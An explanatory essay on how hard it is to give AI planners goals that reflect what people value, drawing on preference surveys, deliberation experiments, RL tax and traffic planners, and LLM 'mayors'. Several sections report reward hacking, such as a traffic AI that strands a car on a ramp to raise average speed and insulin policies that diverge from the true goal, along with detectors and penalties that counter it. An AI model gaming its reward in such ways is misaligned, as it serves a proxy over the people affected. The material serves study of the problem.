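In April 2011 Britain's Office for National Statistics added four questions to a survey that reaches 200,000 adults a year. The office asked people how satisfied they were with their lives, how worthwhile they found the things they did, and how happy and how anxious they had felt the day before. A government could easily use the answers to define an AI's goal.

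*Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) tested how well such a list would capture what people want. The researchers compiled 136 aspects of wellbeing from philosophy, psychology and economics, then surveyed Americans online. Their main results come from 4,608 people, a varied but not representative sample. Each person chose between pairs of imaginary options that differed on two to six aspects. One option might offer somewhat better health and the other much better sleep, with everything else the same. Some pairs concerned the person's own life, and others were votes on a national policy that would affect everyone. A computer picked the aspects at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

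In choices about their own lives, people ranked life satisfaction 11th out of 108 aspects, doing worthwhile things 20th, feeling happy 39th and not feeling anxious 92nd. Their families' wellbeing, their health, being a good person and financial security all ranked above these four British measures. In policy votes, freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power ranked first. GDP ranked below 88 of the 108 aspects of people's lives.

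People may still value growth even though they ranked GDP low. Respondents had to assume that everything the survey didn't mention stayed the same, including jobs, health and security, and growth that improves none of those is worth little. But an AI whose goal is GDP would pursue growth even without those benefits. If it could finish roads sooner by handing contracts to favoured firms without open bidding, it would have a reason to sacrifice what these respondents cared about most. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2015), the researchers doubted that any small set of questions could measure wellbeing adequately.

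Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, put numbers on the trade-offs. They reduced a list of more than 2,000 aspects to 126 and recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks. Respondents rated each aspect of their lives from 0 to 100, then chose between small changes to those ratings. The analysis assumes that, apart from random error, a person chooses aspect A over aspect B when

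(value of a point of A) × (points of A) > (value of a point of B) × (points of B)

Someone who prefers 2 more points of sleep to 6 more points of excitement values a point of sleep at least three times as much as a point of excitement. The researchers used 574,282 choices by 896 people to estimate that parents valued a point of their children's health 67 times as much as a point of the average aspect. A point of life satisfaction was worth only about twice the average. On these figures, a typical parent would choose a 1-point rise in their children's health over an 8-point rise in life satisfaction.

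A point of health may not be comparable to a point of satisfaction, but the order of the aspects hardly changed when the researchers measured each one by how much it varied between people. The weights only compare things within one person's life, so a council can't use them to decide how to weigh one resident against another.

### What people disagree about

People can oppose the same policy for different reasons. One resident may vote against a clinic because she doubts it would shorten waiting times, which is a question of fact. Another may think the council shouldn't provide healthcare, which is a disagreement about goals. A third may want the clinic but want a park more, so he disagrees only about how much weight each goal should get. Better evidence on waiting times could persuade the first resident but not the third.

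The 2012 survey found little disagreement about ends, at least on average. In choices about people's own lives, all but two of 113 aspects made an option more attractive. Political groups also weighed these aspects similarly. The correlation between liberals' and moderates' weights was 0.86, where 1 would mean that the weights rose and fell together exactly. In policy votes, the correlation between liberals and conservatives was only 0.60, and Benjamin and colleagues found some very large gaps:

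| Aspect of national policy | Liberals' rank | Conservatives' rank |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of animals, nature and the environment | 1 | 113 |
| People's ability to have and raise children | 111 | 8 |

These gaps are the widest among hundreds of comparisons, and each respondent cast only five of the votes used to measure them, so chance has probably exaggerated them. Still, people who want similar things for themselves apparently want quite different things from their government.

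The 2025 survey asked people only about trade-offs in their own lives. Their weights differed far more within groups such as men, graduates or Republicans than between them, so a council that consulted one representative of each group would miss most of the disagreement. But Benjamin and colleagues also found that much of this disagreement reflects people's circumstances. People in poor health, for example, tend to value a further point of health more than healthy people do. A healthy resident who puts little weight on clinics might put much more on them after a bad diagnosis. If so, the healthy and the sick don't really have conflicting values, and a formula that fixed each resident's weights at the date of the survey would wrongly treat their values as conflicting.

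The largest survey of moral disagreement, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), asked visitors to a website which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. The groups differed on up to nine factors, including number, age, sex, social status and whether they were crossing legally. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People mostly chose to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones, so visitors saved the young about three times out of four.

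The researchers compared 130 countries and found three broad clusters, which differed mainly in how much weight people gave each factor. The preference for the young was weaker in an Eastern cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a Southern cluster made up largely of Latin American countries. Among the 492,921 people who gave details about themselves, no preference reversed direction when responses were split by age, education, sex, income, politics or religion. Awad and colleagues concluded that the disagreements were substantial but might not prevent agreement on a common set of rules.

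Visitors chose to take part, and they probably tended to be young, internet-savvy and interested in new technology. They also had to choose one group or the other, which made it hard to say that a car shouldn't consider age at all. A German government commission took that view in 2017 and ruled out any distinction by personal features. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) let people say that a car should treat both lives equally, most did. An AI trained on the original decisions would have learned a preference that many of the same people might reject as a general rule for cars.

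### Weighing gains to richer and poorer people

In *Who Should Get Money?*, Capozza and Srinivasan (2024) ran two experiments with about 4,000 Americans to measure how much more people value a dollar for a poorer person than for a richer one. Each participant saw the real incomes, after tax and benefits, of two other people who had each received $1,500. The participant then chose between changes to those sums, and the choices affected the actual payments. Some changes helped the poorer person but reduced the total.

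On average, people valued a dollar for one recipient at 66 cents if it went to someone with twice the income, so they would take $1.50 from the richer person to give the poorer one $1. Sixty-five per cent of participants favoured the poorer recipient, though Republicans and people with above-average incomes did so less strongly. The choices didn't mention government, so disputes about waste or about whether taxes discourage work could not affect the answers. Mistaken beliefs about social mobility, the number of poor people or the taxes people pay didn't explain how participants weighted the recipients either, so the remaining disagreement is probably about values.

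A council could use these answers in its own formula. They correspond to values between 0.3 and 0.6 for ε, the number that sets how much extra weight the formula gives to poorer people. At any value in that range, the city's AI would choose the Growth tax plan, which leaves a typical person in the poorest third with £10,000. Economists often assume a value of 1, at which the AI would choose the Mixed plan and that person would have £18,000. Residents whose honest answers implied a value of 0.6 might be appalled that the AI chose the Growth plan.

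A council could instead have its AI infer from existing tax law how strongly to favour poorer people. Capozza and Srinivasan estimate that participants' weights favoured poorer people three to six times as strongly as the American income tax schedule does. About half the gap disappears if one assumes the schedule gives high earners' views extra influence. An AI that learned its goal from the tax code could therefore copy the political influence of the rich and treat it as what the public wants.

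Part of any such weight reflects the fact that an extra pound usually makes less difference to a rich person's life. The rest reflects a moral preference for helping the poor. *Distributional weighting and welfare-equity tradeoffs*, a paper on cost-benefit analysis, argues that analysts should correct for the factual part and leave the moral part to politicians whom voters can hold to account. The American experiments measured the two together, since participants could favour the poorer person for either reason. A council that followed the paper's advice therefore couldn't give its AI the survey's figure unadjusted.

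### Whether the answers are stable

In the 2012 survey, each aspect had less influence when the options listed more of them. The relative weights also shifted. Between versions that listed different numbers of aspects, the weights had correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 for personal choices but only 0.52 to 0.70 for policy votes. Some of that instability is statistical noise, since people cast fewer policy votes. The rest suggests that people's opinions about national policy are less settled than their opinions about their own lives, which makes it harder to build a public goal from their policy opinions.

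People may also give answers that make them look good. In both surveys, relative income and other forms of status ranked near the bottom, although much research suggests that people care about them. Benjamin and colleagues asked respondents whether someone would understate their desire for each aspect because it might look bad. The answers explained 15 per cent of the variation in the weights, and correcting for them left the order largely unchanged. The earlier paper suggests that people may have reported the preferences they would like to have, and that these may be a better guide to what is good for them. Using those preferences to set a goal seems reasonable, but a planner that assumed nobody cared about status would badly misjudge how people respond to its policies.

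Most of these choices were also hypothetical. Benjamin and colleagues cite an experiment with beef steaks in which people may have exaggerated how much they would pay for a steak when no money changed hands, but not how much extra they would pay for a better one. This supports using surveys to estimate relative values. However, people are used to buying steaks, and an experimenter cannot test whether they would really pay what they say for something like a year without loneliness.

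People can interpret the same question about happiness differently. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues asked respondents what they had in mind when they answered, including which parts of life and what period of time. The respondents' interpretations differed from researchers' assumptions and varied between social groups. A planner that averages the answers may therefore combine one resident's rating of this week with another's rating of her whole life.

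People can also endorse a principle but not want to live under it. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported in 2016 that 76 per cent of the Americans they asked thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Respondents liked the idea of other people buying such cars, but wanted one for themselves that protected its passengers. Neither answer is obviously their true preference. If a city programmed its cars to follow the first answer, people might refuse to ride in them.

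These problems are worse for tacit values, because nobody has put them into words. A list of 2,000 aspects can include independence, and pensioners may rate it highly, but the council can't learn from that rating how many seconds they need to cross the road. Boston officials surveyed parents about school start times, but parents later rejected the algorithm's timetable. Showing residents the proposed signal plan for their own street would work better, especially if they could object in their own words. The 2025 survey let respondents object in a small way, by ticking a box if a choice made no sense. But a council can show people only a few of the plans its AI considers, and may leave out the one that would upset them.

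### Whether discussion narrows disagreement

People may change their answers once they hear from others. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with the "Habermas Machine", described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). In their experiments, each member of a small group in Britain wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model then drafted several statements that the group might accept. A second predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose one. Members then criticised that statement, and the machine revised it.

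Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. Results were similar in an online citizens' assembly whose members roughly matched the British population. But the machine did not check facts, so a group could agree on something false. Members communicated through written statements and never had to bargain face to face over anything they stood to lose.

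People can also agree on a general statement while disagreeing about policy. All three groups in the invented city might endorse a statement that the council should improve health while protecting green spaces and keeping streets safe. An AI choosing one service to fund with the grant would learn almost nothing from that statement. A better test for a planner would be whether discussion brings the weights people give these goals closer together, or at least makes the losers more willing to accept the result.

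In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements, so each person judged only a few dozen. Participants broadly agreed that the chatbot should be impartial, give balanced information and be accessible to people with disabilities. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed about as well on language and mathematics.

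The organisers kept statements that had broad support and dropped those that divided people, such as whether the chatbot should put the common good above individual rights. This is sensible for a chatbot, which can decline to take sides, but a tax authority has to weigh the two every time it sets a rate. The sample also excluded people outside the United States and those who knew little about AI, some of whom would depend on a benefits office run by an AI.

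In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank alternative chatbot answers. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The rankings matched the document in most cases, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't. But it held back some changes that participants favoured, including one that would have allowed more tailored political content. OpenAI therefore kept control over the outcome. That may be acceptable for a private product, but a public authority would need a better answer to who decides when the people it consults disagree with it.

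### Replacing respondents with simulations

Residents would soon tire of being consulted about every plan, so some researchers propose asking simulated people instead. In a 2024 study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model use each transcript to predict that person's survey answers. On a standard social survey, the model matched participants' answers 85 per cent as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. If that accuracy carried over to local policy, a city could test thousands of traffic-signal plans on simulated residents overnight.

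In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue against relying on simulation results without strict limits. A simulation that predicts survey answers may still be wrong about what people will do under a policy nobody has tried, and officials can't check it against the policies they decide not to adopt. Language models also tend to stereotype minorities, and the records that might correct the stereotypes can reflect past discrimination. Even an accurate simulation can be dangerous, because a government could use a good model of how immigrants behave either to improve their access to healthcare or to find the most effective way of driving them out.

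They propose three preconditions. Officials should not treat a simulation of a marginalised group as a neutral technical finding, and should not give it a significant role in a decision unless its makers have checked it against that group's own accounts. The people being simulated should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and should be able to contest its results. Every important choice should have a named person responsible for it, with independent checks and a way for those affected to seek redress.

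The requirement to involve people early is the most useful one for tacit values. A pensioner who helped design the traffic simulation might mention that she needs to rest halfway across the road, which a model that left out walking speed would not show. But Luo and colleagues go too far when they count any conflict between a simulation and a community's account as a failure of the model. The surveys give many reasons to think that people misdescribe what they want and what they would do. A conflict is a reason to investigate, because either the simulation or the community's account could be wrong.

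Their conditions would also remove much of the saving that makes simulations attractive, because a city would have to keep consulting the residents it hoped to replace. It could still use simulations to narrow thousands of plans to a handful, then ask real people about those. But real pensioners would never see a plan that the simulated pensioners had wrongly rejected.

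## Experiments with trained AI planners

Researchers also use small simulated societies to train AI planners. Each society is either built in software or played by paid volunteers, and the AI sets policy for it over and over. The usual method is *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. That reward is the planner's explicit goal.

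### A planner that sets taxes

Researchers at the software company Salesforce first described an AI tax planner in *The AI Economist* (2020), and Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) tested it more fully in a second paper of that name. In the simulation, four or ten workers gather wood and stone from a map. They can sell these materials to one another or build houses, which earn between 10 and 30 coins each depending on the builder's skill. Every action takes labour, and a worker's score rises with coins and falls with labour. The planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of each simulated year and shares the revenue equally among the workers at the end.

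The workers learn the behaviour that leaves them best off under the current taxes, while the planner learns which taxes produce the best outcome for society once the workers have adjusted. Training both together is unstable because a good tax can look bad until the workers have adjusted to it. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then exposed them to largely random rates, and only gradually let the planner pursue its goal.

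One version of the goal multiplied equality by productivity:

(1 − N / (N − 1) × Gini) × total coins

N is the number of workers, and the Gini coefficient is a standard measure of inequality. The first factor, equality, is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one worker has everything. Suppose four workers have 10, 10, 10 and 70 coins. Equality is 0.4 and the total is 100, so the score is 40. If taxes leave them with 20, 20, 20 and 30, the total falls to 90 because the best builder works less, but equality rises to 0.89 and the score doubles to 80.

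Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a society without taxes, a simplified American tax schedule and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The formula calculates the best rates from the spread of incomes and how strongly people respond to tax. In a simple economy that met the formula's assumptions, the AI arrived at nearly the same taxes. The AI's taxes scored 12 per cent higher than Saez's on the map with four workers and 8.6 per cent higher with ten. The gains were 8 and 2 per cent under a second goal, a sum of the workers' wellbeing that gave more weight to the poor.

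Saez's formula did worse because it assumes one worker's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on large incomes also hurt the poorest workers, because the best builder bought less wood and stone from them. Zheng and colleagues had tuned the formula to perform as well as it could, so the comparison was reasonably fair.

High earners in the simulation also learned to game the taxes by moving work between years. Suppose the planner takes nothing from the first 40 coins of income, 60 per cent of the next 120, and 20 per cent of anything above that. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 144 in total. If she earns 40 in the first year and 280 in the second, she pays only 96. Alternating like this lowers her tax only when some higher bracket has a lower rate. If the 60 and 20 per cent rates were swapped, she would pay 48 by earning steadily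 and 96 by alternating. Zheng and colleagues saw no such gaming under the American schedule, whose rates rise with income.

In the four-worker economy, the AI instead taxed incomes between 39 and 160 coins most heavily and set its lowest rates just below and just above that range. It still scored best because it had trained against workers who were already avoiding taxes. Real taxpayers can also emigrate, hide income or hire an accountant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the planner's lead depends on people having no responses outside those in the model, and on the choice of welfare formula.

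The product of equality and productivity leaves out labour. If everyone worked twice as long for the same coins, the score would not change, so this goal gives a planner no reason to leave workers any free time. The second goal does count labour, through the workers' wellbeing. Neither goal covers hospitals, illness, privacy or whether taxpayers can understand their tax bills. Zheng and colleagues concede that nobody can explain the AI's schedules intuitively. A real taxpayer with 100 coins might be outraged to face a higher rate on her next coin than someone with 300. The experiment could not have detected this harm, because the simulated workers had no such feelings.

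The work by Zheng and colleagues shows that an AI can optimise a stated goal well against people who resist, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the public would accept the result. They said their taxes were not ready for real policy. A follow-up on pandemic restrictions, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), also declined to endorse its learned policies for actual use.

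### Leaving something out on purpose

To measure divergence, an experimenter needs one goal for training the AI and another for grading it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, set up nine such pairs in four simulators. They were studying *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on its specified reward by behaviour its designers did not want. Six of the pairs concerned traffic or a pandemic:

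| Simulator | Flaw in the training goal | Did the true score fall as the AI grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No |
| Pandemic | No weight on political cost | Yes |

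In the traffic simulator, the AI drives a few cars among many that follow a standard model of human driving. Suppose 20 cars are on a highway and one AI-driven car is waiting to join. If it joins, all 21 slow to 54 miles an hour. If it stops on the ramp for good, the others drive at 60, and the average speed is 57, counting the stopped car as zero. That average is higher, but the passenger in the stopped car never reaches their destination. AIs with small neural networks let the car merge, while those with larger networks stopped it on the ramp.

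Pan and colleagues varied the size of the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator. Larger networks often scored higher on the training goal and lower on the true one. The true score fell in five of the nine pairs, and in four of those it dropped suddenly at a certain size, as the AI switched to a different strategy. A council that found a small model harmless and then bought a larger one might get no warning of such a drop. Giving the traffic AI finer control of its cars also lowered the true score, while its training score stayed about the same.

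The pandemic simulator is modelled on Austin, Texas. Each day the AI receives test results and can raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions on a five-stage scale. The true goal counted health, economic and political effects, but one training goal left out the political ones. A larger network trained on that goal imposed restrictions early, before many people were in hospital, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues treat this as a failure because restrictions without visible illness might cause unrest.

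The early closures are a doubtful example of divergence, because residents might well approve if they learned that the closures had given them emptier wards and lighter restrictions overall. Objections from people who don't know this are not enough to show divergence. The passenger left on the ramp is a stronger example, since it is much harder to imagine an informed passenger approving of that.

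Checking whether the training goal was positively correlated with the true goal would have missed most of these failures, because in most of the simulations it was. Pan and colleagues also built detectors that compared each policy with a trusted one and flagged large differences. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. One detector scored 88 per cent on policies whose training goal ignored political cost, but 57 per cent on those whose training goal measured speed near the junction. Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task.

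### The true goal is also a formula

Whether an AI is hacking its reward can depend on which goal researchers choose as the true one. In Pan and colleagues' fourth simulator, an AI gives insulin to a diabetic patient. They trained it to reduce medical risk but graded it on cost, from the point of view of a patient who can't afford much. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall, even after counting the savings from avoided hospital visits. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used a similar simulator with the goals roughly reversed, so that the true goal was the patient's health and the flawed one put too much weight on the price of insulin. Spending freely to keep a patient safe would be reward hacking in the first experiment but would serve the true goal in the second.

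Both choices are defensible, for different patients, but researchers cannot decide between them by measuring anything within the simulator. In such experiments, divergence means that the AI departed from a formula the researchers wrote and chose to treat as the true goal. The results can show how an omission does damage, but not how much a real council's formula would leave out. Pan and colleagues could remove political cost from the goal only because somebody had already thought of it and put a number on it. A value that nobody has stated would be missing from both the AI's goal and the true one, so the researchers would measure no loss.

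### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues explain why sensible measures fail, and propose a remedy. They start from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, and call a measure a correlated proxy if it tends to rise and fall with the true goal under that policy. Average speed is a correlated proxy because faster traffic means shorter journeys when people drive normally. Higher average speed no longer means shorter journeys if some cars stop on a ramp for good, but people hardly ever do this, so nobody notices the problem. The researchers define reward hacking as what happens when an AI trained on the proxy does worse by the true goal than the base policy did.

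The remedy is to penalise the AI for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1 / r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where r is the correlation between proxy and true goal, and both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The last term, χ², measures how far the AI's situations depart from the usual ones. It is 1 if the AI spends all its time in half of the usual situations, reaching each twice as often as before, and 4 if it spends all its time in a fifth of them, reaching each five times as often.

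Suppose r is 0.8. If a cautious plan raises the proxy by 0.9 with χ² at 1, the true goal must rise by at least 0.38. For a bolder plan that raises the proxy by 1.1 with χ² at 4, the lower bound on the true goal's change is −0.13, so the plan could leave people worse off even though it scores higher. As with the quantilizer, which picks at random from the better ordinary plans, this protection doesn't require anyone to list what might go wrong.

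The results on the true goal were as follows. All scores are negative, so nearer zero is better:

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.3 |
| Proxy alone | −57.4 | −29.6 |
| Proxy with the best penalty on unusual situations | −1.15 | −10.2 |
| True goal | −0.93 | −2.7 |

An AI trained only on the traffic proxy did about 25 times worse than the base policy. With a penalty for departing from the base policy, it achieved roughly 84 per cent of the improvement gained by training on the true goal. In the pandemic experiment, the AI with the penalty achieved only about 21 per cent, so staying close to the base policy ruled out most of the improvement that a better policy could have brought.

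The penalty has to apply to the situations the AI reaches, not just to its individual decisions. In the insulin simulator, an AI gave slightly less insulin than usual each time. Each decision looked ordinary, but together they led to dangerous glucose levels. An AI running the city's traffic signals could similarly shorten the pedestrian phase by one second a month, and no single change would be large enough to worry an engineer. Penalties on decisions alone gave no real improvement over the base policy in either the insulin or the pandemic simulator.

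A council would find the method harder to use than Laidlaw and colleagues did. They tried several penalty strengths and reported the best, which they could identify because their code contained the true goal. The formula for setting the strength in advance requires r, which a council could only estimate by having people judge a sample of outcomes. The method also preserves whatever the old policy gets wrong, as the quantilizer does.

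The problem also occurs outside simulators. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces it to how developers train modern AI. They reward high user ratings as a stand-in for helpful conversation, and passing tests as a stand-in for working software. Since these measures only partly capture what people want, AIs learn unwanted ways of scoring well. A planner built from a language model could keep such habits, whatever goal a council gave it.

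### Planners that have to win votes

Researchers can train a planner to win votes instead of writing a formula for a good society. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, did this at DeepMind with a group investment game. Four players receive coins each round. One gets 10, and the other three each get the same amount, from 2 to 10 depending on the version. Each player puts some coins into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60 per cent and is divided according to a rule. Players try two rules for ten rounds each, then vote on which to use in a final round that also pays real money. Across three experiments, 4,776 people took part.

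Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of her 10 coins, and each of the others puts in all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. Three familiar rules divide it very differently:

| Rule | Rich player | Each poorer player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Equal shares reward people who contribute nothing, and contributions declined over time under that rule. The second rule preserves the original inequality. The third counts a poor player's effort the same as a rich player's, but here the rich player puts in 5 coins and gets back 3.9, so she has little reason to contribute.

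Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate earlier players, then trained the planner to win these virtual players' votes. The resulting rule was closest to the third rule, but paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. It won 66.2 per cent of real players' votes against equal shares, 60.8 per cent against the second rule and 54.5 per cent against the third. In the two most unequal versions of the game, it won 47.4 per cent against the third rule, a statistical tie. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players as referees to divide the fund and paid them £2 for each vote they won, but the AI won 63.3 per cent of the votes against them.

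A planner can win votes by pleasing most people at the expense of the rest. Koster and colleagues raise this objection themselves and suggest adding protections for minorities to the planner's goal. In their game the minority was the one rich player, who was protected because everyone lost out if she stopped contributing. This happened under a second planner, which Koster and colleagues trained with simulated players who learned to maximise their own returns instead of imitating people. When players started with unequal amounts, this planner paid out mainly to the three poorer ones, and the rich player soon stopped contributing. Across all versions of the game, the original planner received 57.2 per cent of the votes.

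So the rich player was safe because the majority needed her coins. A minority with little to contribute would not have this protection. If three well-off players could outvote one poor player, a planner might win every election by giving the poor player nothing. This case is more worrying for public institutions, because many people who depend on a benefits office have neither votes nor money to withhold.

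Votes have an advantage over formulas because players can vote against a rule they dislike without being able to say why. Koster and colleagues found that a player's own payout, relative to the coins they started with, was the most consistent predictor of their vote. But when the planner competed with two of the three familiar rules, payouts and contributions did not fully explain the result, and the researchers concluded that something else had influenced people. The planner couldn't learn directly from that other influence, because the virtual voters it trained with voted only on relative payouts. So even a planner designed to please voters was working from a proxy for what they wanted. Koster and colleagues proposed the method as a way to find policies for elected representatives to consider, and did not want the planner itself to govern.

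The group then studied shared resources such as fisheries. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) gave a planner a pool of money to divide among four players each round. Players could keep their share or return some of it, and whatever they returned grew by 40 per cent. The game ended if the pool ran out. The planner's goal was to maximise the total that players kept over the whole game, and voting played no part in it.

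In the first experiment, 640 people played for up to 40 rounds. Dividing the pool equally encouraged people to keep everything, and only 5 per cent of those games finished with all four players still receiving money. When the pool was divided in proportion to what people had returned, 60 per cent of games lasted to the end, but never with all four players still receiving money, because anyone who fell behind had less to return and so received even less. Under the AI, 65 per cent of games lasted to the end, and in more than half of those all four players were still receiving money. Players kept about 150 per cent more than under the proportional rule, and the Gini coefficient was roughly half as high. The AI gave generously when the pool was full, and it cut off players who kept too much but soon let them back in.

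The planner had not been told to value equality. It included people because the pool did better when more of them contributed, so a planner can still promote a value missing from its goal if that value helps raise the score. This helps only people who can contribute. A player too ill to return anything would be a pure loss to this planner. For a family on benefits, even a short time without money could be disastrous. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies a setting closer to real societies, in which people form a network and each person is also a local pool.

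Koster and colleagues also examined what their AI planner was doing and wrote a simpler rule that people could follow. The rule performed about as well as the planner, and players liked it more. They may have liked being able to understand it, or something else about how it treated them. The planner's goal didn't include popularity or clarity, and the researchers found the preference only because they had real people play under both.

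## Experiments with language-model agents in charge

The planners that set taxes and drove cars in simulators had no information about people beyond what their programmers had put in. A large language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including complaints about short green lights, pleas to benefits offices and descriptions of what people owe their parents. If a council asked one to cut journey times, it might well point out that old people need longer to cross the road. The worry about explicit goals could then be out of date, because nobody would have to write the goal as a formula.

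### Knowing what people value and acting on it

The researcher Matthew Barnett made a version of this objection in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4. He aimed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers had long warned about machines that carry out instructions with disastrous results. In 2017 one of them, Nate Soares, had illustrated the danger with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom in *Fantasia*. Mickey wants it to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room because his instruction leaves out everything else he cares about. Barnett doubted that AI systems of the near future would fail dramatically at tasks like this. He argued roughly as follows:

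1. A safe AI needs, among other things, some way of telling good outcomes from bad that is about as reliable as a person's judgment.
2. MIRI's researchers expected this to be very hard to build, because human values are complex.
3. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers when people ask it which outcomes are good, and it gives them in plain words that anyone can check.
4. Therefore this part of the problem is easier than MIRI thought, even if making an AI act on those answers is still hard.

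Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent machine to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. The hard part, he said, is shaping what the machine prefers. Soares had likewise said that an AI could learn about human values by reading Wikipedia and watching people, and that the difficulty lay in making it care about them. Another defender of MIRI compared consulting GPT-4 to phoning a stranger and asking what is good, which is just as easy to program and would do nothing to make a powerful machine safe. One of Barnett's supporters answered that a stranger is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the machine that makes the decision.

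Step 3 matters far more to a council than what MIRI's researchers once believed, which took up much of the dispute. If an AI could judge outcomes as well as a person does, the council wouldn't have to list every value in advance. But that level of judgment may not be good enough when the AI searches through a very large number of plans. Suppose the city's AI drafts ten million signal plans, and a million of them have pedestrian phases so short that pensioners would stay at home. If a language model catches 9,999 in every 10,000 of these bad plans, it still misses a hundred. Short pedestrian phases score well, so the winning plan could easily be one of that hundred.

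According to a more moderate reply to Barnett, today's models act on people's preferences much of the time, but might stop doing so if developers also trained them for other goals, used them in unfamiliar situations or made them optimise much harder. There is no agreed method of looking inside a model to find out what it prefers, but researchers can put one in charge of something and watch what it does.

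### A mayor told to be fair and efficient

A council that instructs its AI in ordinary language doesn't have to pick a social welfare function, but the AI still has to make the trade-offs. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how 20 language models make them. Each model played the mayor of a town whose 12 members were smaller language models of very different ability. In each of 63 games, the mayor handed out 50 tasks, one at a time, each a maths problem or a factual question. Only members who received a task earned a commission for it, whether or not they solved it. If a member failed, the mayor could give the task to someone else.

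Shi and colleagues told the mayor to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", and after each assignment they showed it how the members had done so far. They measured efficiency as tasks solved divided by computing cost, and fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each member received. If half the members shared the tasks equally and the other half got none, fairness would be 0.5. They multiplied the two measures to get an overall score, much as one of the tax planner's goals multiplied equality by productivity.

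| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring model (DeepSeek-V3-0324) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Worst-scoring model (GPT-5-High) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Choose a member at random | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Choose from the members with the best record | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models lean towards utilitarianism, by which they mean putting output ahead of equality. The fairness scores, which ranged from 0.415 to 0.637, support something like this. A typical mayor left work about as unequally distributed as if half the town had none.

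A mayor that cared only about output could have reached an efficiency of 122, and no model got above 70. The models gave up a lot of equality for rather little efficiency. Choosing members at random outscored 15 of the 20 models, and always choosing whoever had had the fewest tasks outscored them all. So some of the inequality was probably a mistake, not a preference. Shi and colleagues gave the mayor each member's results on standard tests at the start, and several models kept relying on those results after the members' actual work had shown who was good value. GPT-5-High's allocations correlated at 0.80 with the test results, compared with 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3-0324.

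"Utilitarian" is also an odd word for these choices. Commissions were the only thing in this town that could add to anyone's wellbeing, so if a member's first commission does them more good than their fortieth, a utilitarian mayor would have reason to spread the work around.

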